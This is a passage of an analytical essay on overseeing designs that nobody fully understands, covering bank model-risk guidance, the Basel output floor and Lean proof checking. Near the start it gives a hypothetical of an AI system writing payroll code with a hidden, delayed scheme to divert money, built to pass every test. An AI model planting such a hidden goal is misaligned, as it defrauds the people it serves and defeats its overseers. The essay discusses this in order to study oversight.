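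Understanding a design also makes it easier to repair. A mechanic who finds worn brakes can replace them and leave the engine alone. Engineers who find an error in a neural network usually have to train it further, which may change how it behaves elsewhere. Sometimes engineers can run the search for a design again instead of repairing the old one. The NASA team did this when its satellites' orbit changed, and it worked because the team knew exactly what had changed and had time to test the new antennas. An operator whose grid program has just blacked out a city by mistake may have neither that knowledge nor time for testing.

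A third hope is that people who understand a design will notice if it has a hidden aim. Suppose an AI system writes a payroll program that pays everyone correctly until next March, then starts diverting a few pence from each payment to another account. The company could run all of last year's payrolls through the program without finding an error, but a programmer who read the code might notice the date and the account number. The hidden aim is much harder to spot if the code is deliberately obscure, or if the harmful behaviour is spread across millions of numbers in a neural network instead of written in a line of code.

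Finally, an overseer can question someone who understands the design. An engineer who signs off a bridge can explain why it should hold, and other engineers can look for mistakes in the reasoning. A company could accept responsibility for a design it doesn't understand by promising to compensate anyone the design harms. This would give it a reason to be careful, but after an accident nobody there could say whether the same thing was about to happen again.

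### SR 11-7: the American rules of 2011

Bank supervisors have been trying to put this view into practice for years. The Basel rules already required banks to use plausible criteria and clear documentation in their capital models. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applied a more detailed version of these standards to almost every model a bank used, including those for approving loans and valuing investments. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is usually called SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number.

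According to this guidance, models cause harm in two main ways. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it was not built to do. For example, a bank might take a model that predicts mortgage defaults among salaried employees and use it for self-employed borrowers. To avoid this mistake, somebody has to know the model's limits as well as its average accuracy.

SR 11-7 called for three kinds of checks on each model. The one closest to a requirement that designs be understandable was an evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense, regardless of how well it has performed. Developers had to document the model's theory and logic, which published research and sound industry practice should generally support, and compare the model with alternative theories. Reviewers then examined the choice of variables,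 the main assumptions and the data.

Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates small companies' probability of default. A reviewer would ask why it uses cash flow and debt but not the age of the company, and whether the data included a recession. The reviewer would then change the inputs slightly. If a 1% fall in a company's sales raised its estimated probability of default from 2% to 9%, something would probably be wrong. The reviewer would also try extreme values to find the conditions in which the model stops working. The reviewer can do all of this before the bank uses the model to make loans.

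The second check was *ongoing monitoring* once the model was in use. The bank had to confirm that the input data were still accurate, that nobody had altered the code without permission, and that the model still suited the bank's customers and products. It also had to record how often staff overruled the model. If they did so often, or if their changes consistently improved its results, the model probably needed revision. The agencies considered these checks particularly important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

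The third was *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted 100 defaults among 10,000 loans and there were 180, the bank had to work out whether the model had left out something important or the difference was due to chance. One form is *backtesting*, which makes this comparison over a period the developers did not use to build the model. For models that predict events years ahead, the agencies also wanted early-warning measures, since a bank could wait a very long time for a proper backtest.

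All three checks depended on *effective challenge*, critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and authority to get it changed. SR 11-7 said reviewers should generally be people who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. It warned against relying on the model's users for criticism, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending manager, for example, is more likely to complain about a model that turns away good customers than about one that approves too many loans. As evidence that reviewers had enough authority, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a review had changed a model.

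Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to understand a model's design as well as check its results, and neither could substitute for the other. A model with a good record could still fail validation if its design made no sense, and the bank was supposed to reject it if the faults were too serious to fix.

### SR 26-2: the American rules of 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three checks and effective challenge but is less demanding in several places.

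| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory behind the model | document it, generally with support from published research and industry practice | important for some models; other assessments may be more practical for others |
| Benchmarking against other models | part of ongoing monitoring | also a possible way to assess conceptual soundness |
| Reviewers | generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | expertise, "sufficient independence" and standing |
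| Use before review | where a lack of data or another limitation prevents review, with other controls | where, for example, the business need is urgent, with other controls |
| Frequency of review | at least once a year | depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | no exclusion | excluded |
| Banks it is meant for | all, in proportion to their use of models | mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

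The most important change for legibility is in the definition of conceptual soundness. For some models, banks may now find "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical than evaluating the theory. These two alternatives are quite different.

Reviewers can use an interpretability measure to learn something about how a model reached its answers. Flint describes a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs. If the average borrower has a 2% chance of default and the model gives one company 4%, the method might attribute 1.5 percentage points of the difference to weak cash flow and 0.5 to high debt. Flint thinks this is useful for checking simple predictive models but won't reveal much about a model that runs a complicated procedure internally. Even so, it could catch some serious mistakes. It might have shown that asthma was lowering patients' risk scores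 in the pneumonia network, which a doctor would have known to question.

Benchmarking compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or source of data. This provides useful evidence, but only about results. Two neural networks trained on the same ten good years of lending could give similar predictions for nearly every borrower and both greatly underestimate the risk in a recession. SR 11-7 warned banks not to take too much comfort from a close match. Under the new wording, a bank could arguably call a model conceptually sound without anyone understanding how it works.

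There is a reasonable case for the change, but it relies on results, and credit models meet few of the conditions that make results reliable. The case is that a modern machine-learning model may have thousands of parameters and no economic theory behind them. If examiners demand a theory anyway, the bank's staff will probably write one after finishing the model, and Flint's objection to explanations added afterwards applies to that theory too. A bank that openly says it has no theory, and shows how its model compares with five others, may give its reviewers better information.

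The agencies also changed the consequences of ignoring the guidance. SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, it adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore no longer object just because nobody has reviewed a model's design. The examiner would have to argue that the missing review is itself unsafe, or show that the bank has broken the law.

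### What the American rules leave out

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (which produces text, code or images) and agentic AI (which takes actions) as "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models. The exclusion seems to depend on the type of model, regardless of who made it. If an AI agent wrote an ordinary statistical model of loan defaults, the guidance would presumably cover the model but not the agent.

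Many other AI-designed artifacts would fall outside SR 26-2 for a different reason, which is that they don't meet its definition of a model. It defines a model as a *complex* quantitative method and excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An AI-written program that routes payments between accounts would probably not count, however hard it was to read. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count either, although SR 11-7 described spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to error.

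When the new guidance came out, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to collect comments from banks and the public, often before issuing new rules or guidance. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* describes an OCC report that also refers to the request as forthcoming and lists a "lack of explainability" among the problems with more advanced AI. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026.

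In the meantime, examiners have started asking about AI without it. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that they were doing so in routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin announced a framework to help them. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order in September, and doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

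The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks classify AI by the consequences of failure, how much authority they give it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments by itself may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of about nine factors that a bank could consider; another is whether a decision is reversible. The law firm adds that the framework contains no enforceable requirements.

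This approach has an advantage over a uniform legibility mandate because it directs attention to the systems that could do the most damage. But it sets no minimum standard of understanding, even for those systems. A bank could respond to an opaque, high-risk agent by having staff approve each of its actions, and the staff might not be able to tell whether the actions were sensible.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

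The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is stricter about the internal models that banks use to calculate capital. In its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, the ECB says it expects models based on machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide isn't law, but it describes how the ECB applies the law when a bank asks for permission to use a model, so banks have a strong reason to follow it.

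Suppose a bank has a regression with five inputs and a neural network with five hundred. The bank tests both on pairs of companies, one that later defaulted and one that did not. The regression rates the defaulter as riskier in 80% of pairs, and the network does so in 81%. Under the ECB's approach, the bank would have to argue that the extra percentage point justifies using a model that its own staff find much harder to check. That argument would be easier if the network were right in 90% of pairs, but the bank would still have to show that the network was adequately explainable. Under SR 26-2, a comparison with other models may be enough instead.

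Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a milder approach. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, sets out five principles for managing model risk. It suggests that banks consider interpretability and explainability when they rate a model's complexity. A model that is hard to explain can therefore face closer review, but the statement does not ban it.

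Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It does not take effect until May 2027.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is law rather than guidance, and it reaches well beyond capital models. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including most that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Their makers must design them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for most such systems. At the end of 2026, neither the Canadian guideline nor the European law yet required designs to be understandable.

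### Who has to understand, and how well

These texts differ in whose understanding they address. Under the Basel rules, auditors and supervisors should be able to reproduce a bank's ratings. SR 11-7 called for documents detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, whereas SR 26-2 says only that adequate documentation is helpful. Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses a system. A model could easily be clear enough for one of these groups but not another. Its developer might know every equation, while the bank's directors know only that it performs badly in recessions, and it isn't obvious whose understanding should matter more to an overseer.

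It may also be wrong to look for one person who understands the whole design. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner. Flint's definition allows for this, because one engineer can understand the engines and another the wings, as long as each has a simple and accurate story about the other's work. A legibility mandate that required one person to understand everything would rule out much ordinary engineering.

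An AI system might do some of the work of understanding a design. Carter proposes AI "translation" between machine science and human scientists, and an overseer could use something similar to explain a design they don't understand. But an overseer who can't check the explanation has to trust the explainer instead of the design. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem at the leading AI developers, which increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. The people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

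How well somebody has to understand a model is even less clear, since words such as "adequately" and "sufficiently" set no measurable standard. One reviewer might know which inputs matter most to a credit model. A better-informed reviewer might predict the model's output for an unusual borrower, and a third, who knew the model very well, could say for which kinds of borrower its output will be badly wrong. Only the third has the knowledge that an overseer most needs. A supervisor could test for it by showing the reviewer twenty new cases and asking where the model will fail. Neither version of the American guidance includes a test like this.

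Time is also a problem, as it already is for supervisors of banks with a hundred models. A company whose AI system produces a thousand designs a year can't spend weeks on each. Under the American guidance, banks are supposed to concentrate on their most important models, judged by each model's purpose and how much business depends on it. A bank can usually work that out for a credit model, because it knows which loans were approved using the model. It is harder for AI-written code that hundreds of other programs use, because the company may have to understand the code and the programs around it before it can tell how much depends on it.

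## The view that opaque designs may be used but their benefit should be capped

An overseer who can't spend weeks studying each design could let people use it but limit how much they gain from it. The Basel Committee took this approach to banks' internal models in 2017, when it agreed the output floor. Supervisors still have to approve each model, but the floor limits how far the model can lower a bank's capital requirement, even if supervisors miss a serious flaw.

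### How the output floor works

A bank subject to the floor calculates its RWA twice. It first uses whatever methods its supervisor has approved, including its own models, and then repeats the calculation with the standardised approaches alone. Its official RWA is the larger of the modelled figure and 72.5% of the standardised one:

RWA = max(modelled RWA, 72.5% × standardised RWA)

Arnal and Lannoo work through the Basel Committee's own example, a bank whose models halve its figure for credit risk.

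| | Standardised RWA | 72.5% of standardised | Modelled RWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 124 | 89.9 | 62 |
| Market risk | 4 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Operational risk | 12 | 8.7 | 12 |
| Total | 140 | 101.5 | 76 |

Since 101.5 is more than 76, the bank must use 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8%, the capital it needs rises from 6.08 to 8.12. Without models it would need 11.2, so it still benefits from using them.

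The bank no longer gains from a lower estimate. If it cut its credit risk figure from 62 to 40, it would still need capital of 8.12. The supervisor therefore has less reason to worry whether a model that produces 40 is worse than one that produces 62.

The rule compares only the totals. In the example, the bank's figure for operational risk is 3.3 above 72.5% of the standardised figure, which offsets part of the shortfall elsewhere. If the floor applied to each type of risk separately, the bank's RWA would be 104.8. A bank can therefore use very low weights for one kind of loan as long as its other figures are close to the standardised ones.

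### Limits on single estimates and whole asset classes

The Basel Committee also set minimum values for the inputs to the IRB formula. Under *Finalising Basel III*, a bank must use a PD of at least 0.05% for a company or a mortgage borrower, even if its model produces a lower figure. It must assume an LGD of at least 5% on a mortgage and 25% on an unsecured loan to a company.

Suppose a bank's models estimate a PD of 0.02% and an LGD of 10% for a €300,000 mortgage. The Basel formula for mortgages gives a risk weight of about 0.7%, so the bank needs roughly €160 of capital. With the minimum PD of 0.05%, the weight is about 1.4% and the bank needs about €330. The minimum has a good statistical reason, because a bank with 10,000 such borrowers could easily see two defaults in one year (0.02%) and five in the next (0.05%) by chance.

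The output floor can have a much larger effect on a loan like this. If the mortgage is for no more than half the home's value, its standardised weight is 20%, which would require €4,800. A bank that made only loans of this kind would need 72.5% of that, or €3,480 for each one.

The Committee's bans on some models, such as those for shares, go further than a cap. To decide on them, the Committee had to judge which kinds of asset banks can model reliably. The output floor requires no such judgement, which makes it easier to apply, but it treats good and bad models alike.

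### Where 72.5% came from

In March 2016 the Committee said it was considering a floor between 60% and 90%. The range was wide partly because the same percentage would cost some countries' banks much more than others'.

An international floor would raise requirements for many European banks but barely affect their large American rivals. Under a 2010 law, large American banks already had to meet the higher of a modelled and a standardised requirement, which amounted to a floor of 100%. They also sold many of their mortgages to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. European banks tended to keep their mortgages, and their models gave those loans very low weights.

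Central bank governors and heads of supervision postponed a meeting planned for January 2017 because they could not agree. According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted about 75% and France about 70%. They settled on 72.5% that December. The figure seems to have come more from bargaining than from any estimate of how far banks' models understated risk.

Accounts still differ about who wanted the floor. *US blows the floors off Basel III*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, says American regulators "fought hard to include" it. Arnal and Lannoo place the EU among those who pushed hardest for a credible limit on models. That is hard to reconcile with French and German resistance during the negotiations, although Europeans did not all agree.

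### The floor at the end of 2026

The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025. If the bank in the Basel example were in the EU and its figures stayed the same, the floor would affect it as follows.

| Year | Floor | Minimum RWA | Required capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 6.08 (floor has no effect) |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 6.16 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 7.28 |
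| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 7.84 |
| 2030 onwards | 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |

The floor has so far had little effect even on this bank, whose models give barely half the standardised figure. European experience therefore provides little evidence of how banks behave when the floor really limits them.

The EU has also relaxed the floor calculation for some loans. A company without a credit rating normally has a standardised weight of 100%, but until the end of 2032 a bank may use 65% in this calculation if it estimates the company's PD at no more than 0.5%. For a loan of 100, this reduces the contribution to the floor from 72.5 to about 47. Because the estimate comes from the bank's own model, the model affects the floor that is meant to limit its benefit. A bank whose estimate is just above 0.5% therefore has a reason to look for a lower one.

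In 2026 the European Commission consulted on the competitiveness of EU banks, asking whether to change the 72.5% floor, make the temporary relief permanent, and apply the floor only to banking groups as a whole. In July the Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) promised "clear proposals" on the floor but did not say what they would be. Vasques (2026) reported for Euronews that the Commission was preparing its banking reforms for the first quarter of 2027.

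National supervisors disagree about what those reforms should do. France's regulator wants permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). In November, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Banking Authority, which helps write the EU's detailed banking rules, aimed to offer advice before the end of the year. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that, of the options under discussion, making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033.

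Britain will start phasing in the output floor on 1 January 2027 and reach the full 72.5% in 2030. According to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a conference panel, British banks may keep their existing market risk models until 2028, which leaves time to see what the United States does. Large Japanese banks have applied Basel III in full since March 2024.

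In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (March 2026) describes a single set of requirements for the largest banks. The proposal has no general output floor, but it also removes internal models for credit and operational risk, so there would be no modelled figure to limit in those areas. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains that banks could still use models for market risk, where frequent data make them easier to calibrate.

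The proposal does loosen the limit for market risk. Arnal and Lannoo note that in some cases a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use the standardised figure when it is lower than the modelled one. If the model gave 120 and the standardised approach 100, the bank could use 100. If the model gave 60, no general floor would stop the bank from using 60. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the proposal was adding to calls for similar treatment in Europe.

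Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote that month on finalizing the American rules.

### The banks' case and a reply

European banks say the floor adds a crude requirement on top of several others that already limit them. The European Banking Federation wants to prolong the temporary relief, apply the floor only at group level and make it more sensitive to risk. It would also like a figure below 72.5%, but emphasises this less. At the Eurofi conference, an industry speaker complained that the floor falls disproportionately on low-risk mortgages and loans to financially strong companies.

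Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the average increase in risk charges at 8% by 2033. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, €500 billion of extra risk-weighted assets (RWAs) would require €40 billion of capital.

Banks also argue that lighter rules would help the economy. The Financial Express' *EU weighing new powers to ease duplicated capital rules for banks* quotes the head of a Spanish banking association, who says simpler rules could let Europe's banks lend over €2 trillion more. That estimate covers banking rules in general, so it doesn't show how much the floor alone reduces lending.

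Arnal and Lannoo reply that the full rules would require little extra capital across the sector as a whole, and that they see no evidence of capital requirements holding back lending in the euro area. They suspect that much of the complaint is about losing the gains from *regulatory arbitrage*, which means lowering a requirement without lowering the risk it is meant to cover. They would rather keep the floor and remove overlaps elsewhere. For example, a supervisor who demands extra capital because a bank's models look doubtful should check that the floor hasn't already dealt with the problem.

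Their claim about lending is plausible for total lending but less so for lending to particular borrowers. The economists Henri Fraisse, Mathias Lé and David Thesmar found that French banks lent less to a company when Basel II required more capital for the loan. A floor could therefore reduce lending to safe, unrated companies even if total lending stayed the same. The increase in required capital may also be several times larger for a specialised mortgage bank than the sector-wide average.

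Arnal and Lannoo also cite Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed rescuing a few months later, to show how far reported capital can diverge from real risk. The example is a rather weak argument for the floor. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, which the floor doesn't address, and held large amounts of government debt, much of which has a weight of zero under the standardised approach too.

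A better-targeted objection is that supervisors have already fixed the models. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports this view from a deputy head of the French supervisor. The European Central Bank's review between 2016 and 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings and raised banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. But Arnal and Lannoo point out that substantial unexplained differences between banks remained afterwards. If a review that large couldn't remove them, there is a reasonable case for a limit that doesn't depend on inspections.

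### When the loans really are safe

The floor has most effect on banks with low modelled figures. Some of those banks have optimistic models, but others simply have safe loans.

Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 to unrated companies. The standardised weight is 100%, so the bank's standardised RWA is 1,000. The companies are unusually sound, and the bank's model correctly gives them a weight of 40%, for an RWA of 400. The floor raises this to 725, and the bank's required capital rises from 32 to 58.

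The bank now has a reason to replace some of its safe loans with loans to weaker companies that have a modelled weight of 90% and pay more interest. If it replaced 650 of the 1,000, its modelled RWA would be 350 × 40% + 650 × 90% = 725, equal to the floor. Nearly two-thirds of its lending would be much riskier, but it would need no more capital than before, a problem that Basel I also had.

Several things may stop a bank from doing this. Its managers may not want riskier loans, its creditors may object, and its supervisor can demand extra capital for risks that the formula misses. But the supervisor would first have to notice that the loans had become riskier, and the floor was appealing partly because it relied less on supervisors noticing such changes.

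The problem also explains the dispute over whether to apply the floor to groups or to each subsidiary. Suppose the bank with safe loans belongs to the same group as a riskier lender, which has a modelled RWA of 900 and a standardised RWA of 1,000. If the floor applies to each bank, their RWAs are 725 and 900, or 1,625 in total. If it applies only to the group, it raises the modelled total of 1,300 to 1,450. The group's RWA is then 175 lower because the riskier lender's high modelled figure partly offsets the safe lender's low one. The EU generally applies the floor at both levels, partly because a country that hosts a subsidiary wants it to have enough capital of its own.

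The floor makes safe banks hold extra capital because overseers cannot reliably tell them from banks that are optimistic about their risks. A more precise rule would spare the safe banks, but an overseer who could identify them reliably would have little need for a floor. The total extra capital that safe banks must hold rises with the number of honest banks.

### Colliard's objection: higher lending rates and more optimistic models

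A tighter floor could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Jean-Edouard Colliard, then an economist at the European Central Bank, made this argument in *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), a theoretical paper on how banks choose their risk models.

In Colliard's model of the market, banks know how risky their loans are and the regulator doesn't. The regulator accepts any risk model within a plausible range. A bank's two sensible choices are to stay out of risky lending, or to report the most optimistic acceptable model and lend as much as the rules then permit. Optimistic reporting is profitable because depositors have insurance and the bank's owners have limited liability, so the owners keep the profit in a good year and the public bears much of the loss in a very bad one.

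Suppose there are 100 banks with capital of 1 each, and borrowers want loans of 100 in total. The most optimistic model gives a capital requirement of 8%, so a bank that uses it can lend 12.5, and eight such banks can meet the whole demand. The regulator, worried about optimism, then raises the minimum requirement to 10%. Each of the eight banks can now lend only 10, for a total of 80. Loans become scarcer and interest rates rise, so banks that had stayed out now find it worth reporting the optimistic model and lending. If borrowers still want 100 at the higher rate, ten banks end up using the optimistic model.

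Each of those banks is safer than before, because it has more capital for every loan. Whether the whole system is safer depends on how much safer each bank becomes. If each bank's chance of failure fell from 5% to 4.5%, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.40 to 0.45. If each bank's chance fell to 3.5% instead, the expected number would drop to 0.35.

The result depends heavily on how borrowers react. If higher rates reduced demand for loans from 100 to 70, seven banks would be enough and fewer would use the optimistic model. Lenders other than banks also weaken the effect, because they lend more when rates rise. Colliard also assumes that banks cannot raise more capital in the short run. Over several years, the original eight could keep some of their profits or sell new shares and return to lending 100.

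The argument fits the output floor only partly. Colliard's later version of *Rational blinders*, written for the European Central Bank, applies it to floors on risk weights. Banks that reach the floor lend less, which raises interest rates and gives other banks a reason to be more optimistic. Under the output floor, a bank with a modelled RWA of 95 and a standardised RWA of 100 could also become more optimistic, but it would gain nothing from lowering its modelled RWA below 72.5. The floor can therefore encourage more banks to be optimistic while limiting how much each of them benefits. Data from real banks would be needed to establish which effect is stronger, and the paper's numerical examples are only illustrations.

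Colliard's diagnosis may matter more than the prediction. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) argues that regulators face a "hidden model" problem, in which a bank knows of a more accurate model but reports a more flattering one. A safety margin is better suited to honest mistakes. The published version of the paper is more favorable to caps. In it, a supervisor audits banks' models to discourage arbitrage, and saves on audits by making capital requirements less sensitive to the models than would otherwise be ideal. A bank that gains little from a low estimate has less reason to distort it, so a floor could make inspections cheaper, though they would still be needed.

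Unlike Colliard's banks, a company with an AI-designed artifact may know no more about the design's weaknesses than the overseer does. If so, a safety margin would suit the problem better than it does in banking.

### An opaque design that saves steel

Suppose a building code's standard method requires 100 tonnes of steel for the roof of a sports hall. An AI system produces a strange-looking roof that passes every test with 60 tonnes, but nobody can explain why it works. Under a 72.5% floor, the builder could use the AI design but must use at least 72.5 tonnes of steel, saving 27.5 tonnes instead of 40.

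This would reduce the reward for finding a design that merely does well in the tests, since going from 72.5 tonnes to 60 would save nothing. It would also leave some margin if the tests had missed something. But a bank can use capital to cover a loss from any source, whereas steel helps only if it is in the right place. If the roof's weakness is a joint that cracks in cold weather, an extra 12.5 tonnes in the main beams will not help, and the added weight could make matters worse. To know where to put the steel, the engineers would need some of the understanding that the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

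Existing structural standards handle this better. American building codes rely on ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, for the loads that a building must withstand. Engineers can calculate wind loads with its formulas or measure them on a scale model in a wind tunnel. The tunnel test often gives a lower figure, but under the 2016 edition, the overall wind load that engineers design for generally can't be less than 80% of the figure from the formulas. If the formulas give a sideways force of 1,000 kilonewtons and the tunnel test gives 600, the engineers must design for 800.

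One reason for caution is that neighbouring buildings may shelter the model in the tunnel, and somebody might later demolish them. If there are no influential neighbours, or the engineers repeat the test with those neighbours removed and include the results, the standard lowers the limit from 80% to 50%. They could then design for 600. Basel's floor stays at 72.5% however much evidence a bank produces for its model. If a floor for AI designs fell when the maker ruled out a specific way of failing, companies would have a reason to investigate their own designs.

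ASCE 7 also limits what engineers can gain from advanced earthquake analysis. They can calculate the total sideways force at the base of a building with a simple formula or with a more detailed analysis of how the building vibrates. The 2010 edition let engineers use the detailed analysis to reduce the total to 85% of the simple formula's figure. The 2016 edition raised this minimum to 100%, after studies suggested that buildings designed to the lower figure were more likely to collapse. Engineers can still use the detailed analysis to work out how the force spreads through the building, but not to design for a smaller total.

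These limits apply to loads, so engineers still decide where the steel goes. If the AI roof uses only 60 tonnes because its shape carries the full standard load more efficiently, neither limit would require more steel, and engineers can check that claim with well-established mechanics. The limits reduce a saving only when it comes from an estimate that the wind or an earthquake will push less hard than the standard method assumes, which is harder to verify. An overseer of AI designs could likewise cap only the savings that depend on something nobody can check.

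### Designs with no standard version

A floor has to be set against a trusted standard. The steel example has one because engineers have long built roofs and have agreed on a method that works. Banks have the standardised approaches, which the Basel Committee has revised repeatedly since 1988.

Even a well-established standard may be wrong in places. If it gives government bonds a weight of zero, then 72.5% of the standardised figure for those bonds is also zero, and the floor requires no capital for them however risky the government becomes. Keeping a standard up to date also costs money, and every bank under the floor has to do the standardised calculation as well as its own. That is tolerable when the standard is a formula, but if an AI system wrote a large program, the standard version might be another large program, which somebody would have to write and maintain just for comparison.

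Some new designs could still have a useful benchmark. Suppose a grid operator's existing rules require 1,000 megawatts of spare generating capacity, and an opaque AI program calculates that 600 is enough. The overseer could let the operator use the program but require at least 725 megawatts. This works because engineers already have a simpler method for setting the safety margin that the program reduces.

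Many AI-designed artifacts are useful instead because they do something nothing else could do. If a new protein binds to a target that no earlier drug could reach, there is no conventional version to compare it with, and it isn't clear what quantity the overseer should take 72.5% of. A microbe designed to break down plastic in the sea would pose the same problem. The overseer could limit how many patients receive the protein, or where people may release the microbe, but would have to choose those limits without a benchmark.

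## The view that a checkable proof can replace understanding

Flint's argument about the sorting program holds for every possible list, but only because people can follow the program. Supporters of the fourth position want the same kind of guarantee for designs that nobody can follow. The maker would supply a proof that the design meets its *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the design is supposed to do. A small, trusted program would then check the proof. The overseer would have to understand the specification, but not the design or the proof.

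A checkable proof could replace understanding because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but may need years to recover them from their product. An overseer could therefore check the work of an AI system much more capable than any person.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs as well as ordinary programs. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed. A proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even would go through four steps:

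1. A person writes the statement: if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even. The library defines "even" as being twice some whole number.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually in shorthand. Since *a* is twice some number *m*, and *b* is twice some number *n*, the proof offers *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*.
3. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the shorthand into a much longer version with every step written out.
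4. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If the proof had offered *m* × *n* by mistake, its double would not match *a* + *b*, and the kernel would reject the proof.

The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of any length. It rejects a false step whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Nobody has to trust the elaborator either. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls it "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

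People do have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. They also have to know which axioms, or starting assumptions, the proof uses, since anyone can add one to a Lean file. For example, some of the Lean theorems in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) rest on an added axiom stating that a computer search returns "true". The paper lists this assumption, but a reader who heard only that Lean had checked the theorems wouldn't know about it. Finally, somebody has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel can't check whether it means what people think it means.

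### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this approach so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every five seconds would take about twelve years of full-time work.

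The people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. The statement came from Mathlib and experts had already vetted it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

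Checking the proof took surprisingly little computing. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers he ran accepted it. Sernau's team also released a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one.

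Mathematicians were certain of the result well before they understood it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report from 22 November, said that nobody had yet understood the proof. The same day, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

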